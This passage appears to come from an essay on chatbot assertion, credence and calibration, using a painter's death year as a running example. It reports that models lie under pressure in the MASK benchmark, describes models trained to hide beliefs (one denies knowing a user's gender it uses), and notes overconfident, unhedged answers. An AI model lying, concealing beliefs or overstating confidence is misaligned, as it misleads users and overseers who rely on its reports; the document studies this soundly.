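Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, raises a different objection, based on what speakers owe each other. In the central cases of assertion, a speaker gives a listener her word and cares about getting things right for him. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect and argues that anyone who shows it deserves it in return. Since we don't owe language models that respect, Almotahari concludes that they lack the attitude and therefore can't assert. The step from showing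 respect to deserving it seems weak, because a system might be disposed to get things right for its users without thereby deserving anything from them.

As a compromise, some philosophers suggest that a chatbot might speak for a person or company, just as a father who sends his young daughter to buy flour makes the request through her. Williams and Bayne object that in a typical conversation with a chatbot, there is no obvious candidate for who is speaking through it. They prefer to call the chatbot's replies proto-assertions, a category they base on how children come to assert things.

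These disputes affect whether we can blame a chatbot for a false answer, but a reader can learn from its answers either way. Almotahari allows that people might learn from language models as they do from reliable clocks. A clock is useful to anyone who knows how its hands depend on the time, and to use a chatbot's answer the same way, a reader has to know how its replies depend on its credences.

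### What an answer reveals under different policies

We use "policy" to mean the rule that connects a model's credences to its replies. Suppose a model's policy is always to give the answer in which it has the highest credence. If a question has four possible answers and the model's credences in them add up to 1, its credence in the answer it gives is at least 0.25, because four numbers that add up to 1 can't all be below 0.25. With a hundred possible answers, the minimum is 0.01.

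A reader can infer more from a model that sometimes abstains. Suppose the model follows the commitment rule and an error is three times as bad as a truth is good. An unhedged answer then shows that the model's credence is above its threshold, which is 0.75 if it is risk-neutral, higher if it is risk-averse and lower if it is risk-seeking. A single sample at a temperature of 1 sets no lower bound on the model's credence, because the software can draw any answer with nonzero probability.

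The table applies these policies to the Hammershøi case, with 1916, 1915, 1918 and "some other year" as the four answers.

| Policy | Credence in a flat answer | Reply in the Hammershøi case |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the likeliest answer | At least 0.25 | "1916" |
| Commitment rule, ρ(p) = √p | Above 0.56 | "I don't know" |
| Commitment rule, risk-neutral | Above 0.75 | "I don't know" |
| Commitment rule, ρ(p) = p² | Above 0.866 | "I don't know" |
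| Draw one answer at a temperature of 1 | Any value above 0 | "1916" with probability 0.45, "1915" with probability 0.30, and so on |

What a reader can infer from a sentence therefore depends on the model's policy for asserting it. These figures are also bounds only on the model's credence. The reader can take a credence above 0.75 to mean that the answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be right only if the model is calibrated on questions of that kind.

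Readers rarely know how confident a chatbot must be before it answers, but they can learn something about this from its other replies. A calibrated model might have a credence in its most likely answer of 0.3 on a third of questions, 0.6 on another third and 0.9 on the rest. It would be right 60 per cent of the time if it always answered. If it answered only when its credence was above 0.75, it would answer a third of the questions and get 90 per cent of those right.

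Suppose a reader thinks these two policies equally likely and sees one flat answer. A model that always answers gives three times as many flat answers, so she should now give that policy a probability of 0.75. Her probability that the answer is right should be 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.675. If the model then replies "I don't know" to another question, she can rule out the policy of always answering, and her probability that the flat answer is right should rise to 0.9.

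A user can tell a model to "answer only if you are at least 75 per cent confident", but models follow stated thresholds too poorly for her to assume that an unhedged answer meets the condition.

### Guessing, misleading and lying

Two models could each give a flat answer to the question about Hammershøi. The first has a credence of 0.40 in 1916, higher than in any other year, and answers "1916". The second has a credence of 0.60 in 1916 and 0.10 in 1915, but answers "1915".

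Whether the flat answers "1916" and "1915" mislead a reader depends on what she expects. If she assumes that a model answers flatly only when its credence is above 0.75, she overestimates its credence in "1916" by at least 0.35 and in "1915" by at least 0.65. "1916" doesn't mislead a quizmaster who expects a best guess, but "1915" does, because the model considers another year more likely. A hedge would make "1916" an honest answer for most readers. The model that says "1915" ought to give a different year, or at least make clear that 1915 isn't its best guess.

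Lying requires more than misleading. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines it as making a statement that conflicts with what one believes, with the intention that someone will accept it as true. On the best-guess view of belief, both models believe that Hammershøi died in 1916, so only the one that answers "1915" contradicts its belief. If belief requires a credence above 0.75, neither model believes that he died in any particular year. But the model that answers "1915" has a credence of 0.90 that he did not die in 1915, so it still believes its answer is false.

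If a credence above one half counts as belief, the model that says "1916" would also believe that its own answer is false, since its credence that he did not die in 1916 is 0.60. So would Jill when she says that Claire will win the lottery. Neither seems to be lying, so it is better to judge a guess against the other answers to the same question than against its own negation.

A reader also can't infer from a misleading reply alone that anything in the model aimed to deceive her, because the software may have drawn "1915" by chance at a temperature of 1.

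To detect lies, an experimenter has to establish what a model believes before looking at what it says under pressure. The MASK benchmark does this with 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. Other prompts ask about the same fact three times without that pressure, and for yes-or-no facts, two more questions ask about related details. Another language model identifies what each reply claims. If the answers given without pressure are inconsistent, MASK records that the model has no belief about the fact and doesn't count its statement as a lie.

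Ren and colleagues list ten models, whose rates of lying ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. Across model families, models trained with more computing power were more accurate about the facts but did not lie less. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had told the truth, and its replies matched MASK's classification in 83.6 per cent of cases. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

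The consistency check makes MASK's standard for belief fairly demanding. Suppose the software drew each neutral answer independently with the probabilities above. The model with a credence of 0.60 in 1916 would give that year three times in a row only about 22 per cent of the time, and the one with a credence of 0.40 only about 6 per cent. MASK would usually classify both as having no belief, so "1915" would not count as a lie. A model with a credence of 0.95 would pass about 86 per cent of the time. The benchmark therefore tests for lies about things a model firmly believes, and it detects few misreported best guesses.

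Even consistent answers may not reveal a belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or learned the reply as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

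They then trained models whose written reasoning shows the hidden belief. One of these models treats the user as female. When it translates the user's words into French, it chooses feminine word endings and explains why in its reasoning, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Such reasoning is much better evidence of a lie than a false sentence alone. But it exists only for beliefs that a model writes down, and establishing that a model has a hidden belief is already a kind of lie detection.

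### Hedges and how readers take them

If models hedged reliably, readers could use the presence or absence of a hedge to judge how far to trust an answer. But a hedge may not match the model's confidence, or it may match a confidence that is itself wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from calibration. A model that says "possibly 1916" whenever its credence is 0.45 is faithful, but it is poorly calibrated if only a fifth of those answers are right.

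*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to measure whether a model's assertions sound as decisive as the consistency of its replies warrants. A language model splits a reply into assertions and rates how decisive each one sounds. The researchers then compare each assertion with many other replies to the same question. If only 45 of 100 replies agree that Hammershøi died in 1916, a flat "1916" sounds more decisive than it should. The researchers choose hedges using a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite".

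Language models can also rank such expressions. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick gave statements with "almost certain" much higher probabilities than statements with "unlikely". But ordinary hedges don't always stand for a fixed range of probabilities. Mandelkern and Dorst note that if Joe has a 45 per cent chance of winning an election and his nearest rival has 25, "Probably Joe" is a natural answer to "Who's gonna win the election?" "Probably 1916" might therefore express a best guess rather than a credence above one half.

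*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings on how models talk about uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues found in 2025 that models favour helpful and decisive replies and hedge little. In a 2023 study, models that explained their reasoning reported an average confidence of 94 per cent, regardless of how good the explanations were. Another study found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If that holds generally, readers get the least information about uncertainty when errors would do the most harm. The review also reports that fine-tuning can make a model's hedges match its uncertainty more closely, so the lack of hedging isn't a fixed feature of language models.

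Readers don't seem to correct for missing hedges. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on overconfident models in more than one language. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with help from ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was wrong, their final answers agreed with it in 9 cases and disagreed in 4. They were slightly more confident on average when they agreed. Participants valued the explanations ChatGPT gave by default, and some lost confidence when a link was broken or ChatGPT changed its answer. The researchers did not design the study to give statistically significant results, and it doesn't show how much the lack of hedging affected participants' reliance.

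A model can also express uncertainty by claiming less. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme give the example of a model whose uncertain answer for the largest city in the United States is Los Angeles. It could instead answer "a coastal city", which is also true of New York, the correct answer. Their system samples many answers and groups those with the same meaning. It starts with the most common group and adds similar ones until they cover a large enough share of the samples. A language model then writes a claim that fits the whole set. The researchers choose the required share using questions with known answers, to keep the error rate below a chosen level.

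With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters gave more factually accurate answers than GPT-4o on a difficult test, because it answered less specifically. In the Hammershøi case, the model could answer "He died between 1915 and 1918". Its credence in that is at least 0.90, twice its credence in 1916, so it can leave out the hedge. Levi's cautious thinker does the same when she accepts only "1916 or 1915". But a reader who needs the exact year still doesn't have it, and she can't tell from the range which year has the highest credence.

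### Asking for a probability

A reader who has to act on an answer may need a probability, because her own R and W determine whether the answer is good enough. Someone filling in a crossword can use a year with a probability of 0.45, but someone writing a museum label should want a much higher probability because an error would be more serious. A flat answer can't serve both of them, since it reflects at most one threshold, which may be neither of theirs.

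It helps to ask the model for the probabilities of definite alternatives, such as that Hammershøi died in 1916, in 1915, in 1918 or in any other year. The four numbers should add up to 1. The reader can then ask again in new conversations with different wording. If 1916 gets 0.45 in one conversation and 0.80 in another, she shouldn't rely on either number. "Are you sure?" is a worse question because some models abandon correct answers in response.

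She can also ask the original question many times and count how often each answer appears. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* found that uncertainty estimated from repeated samples was the most robust of the signals it tested, although collecting the samples takes a lot of compute. If she can ask only once, she could ask for the narrowest range of years that the model rates as at least 90 per cent likely to contain the answer.

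None of these requests guarantees a good probability. Numbers that add up to 1 may show only that the model can do arithmetic. A number that stays the same across conversations can be wrong every time, and may reflect the model's readiness to stand by an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. A model that lies about the year could also lie about its confidence. To find out whether answers given at 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time, the reader would have to check many similar answers against an independent source. For a single painter, it would be quicker to check the year.
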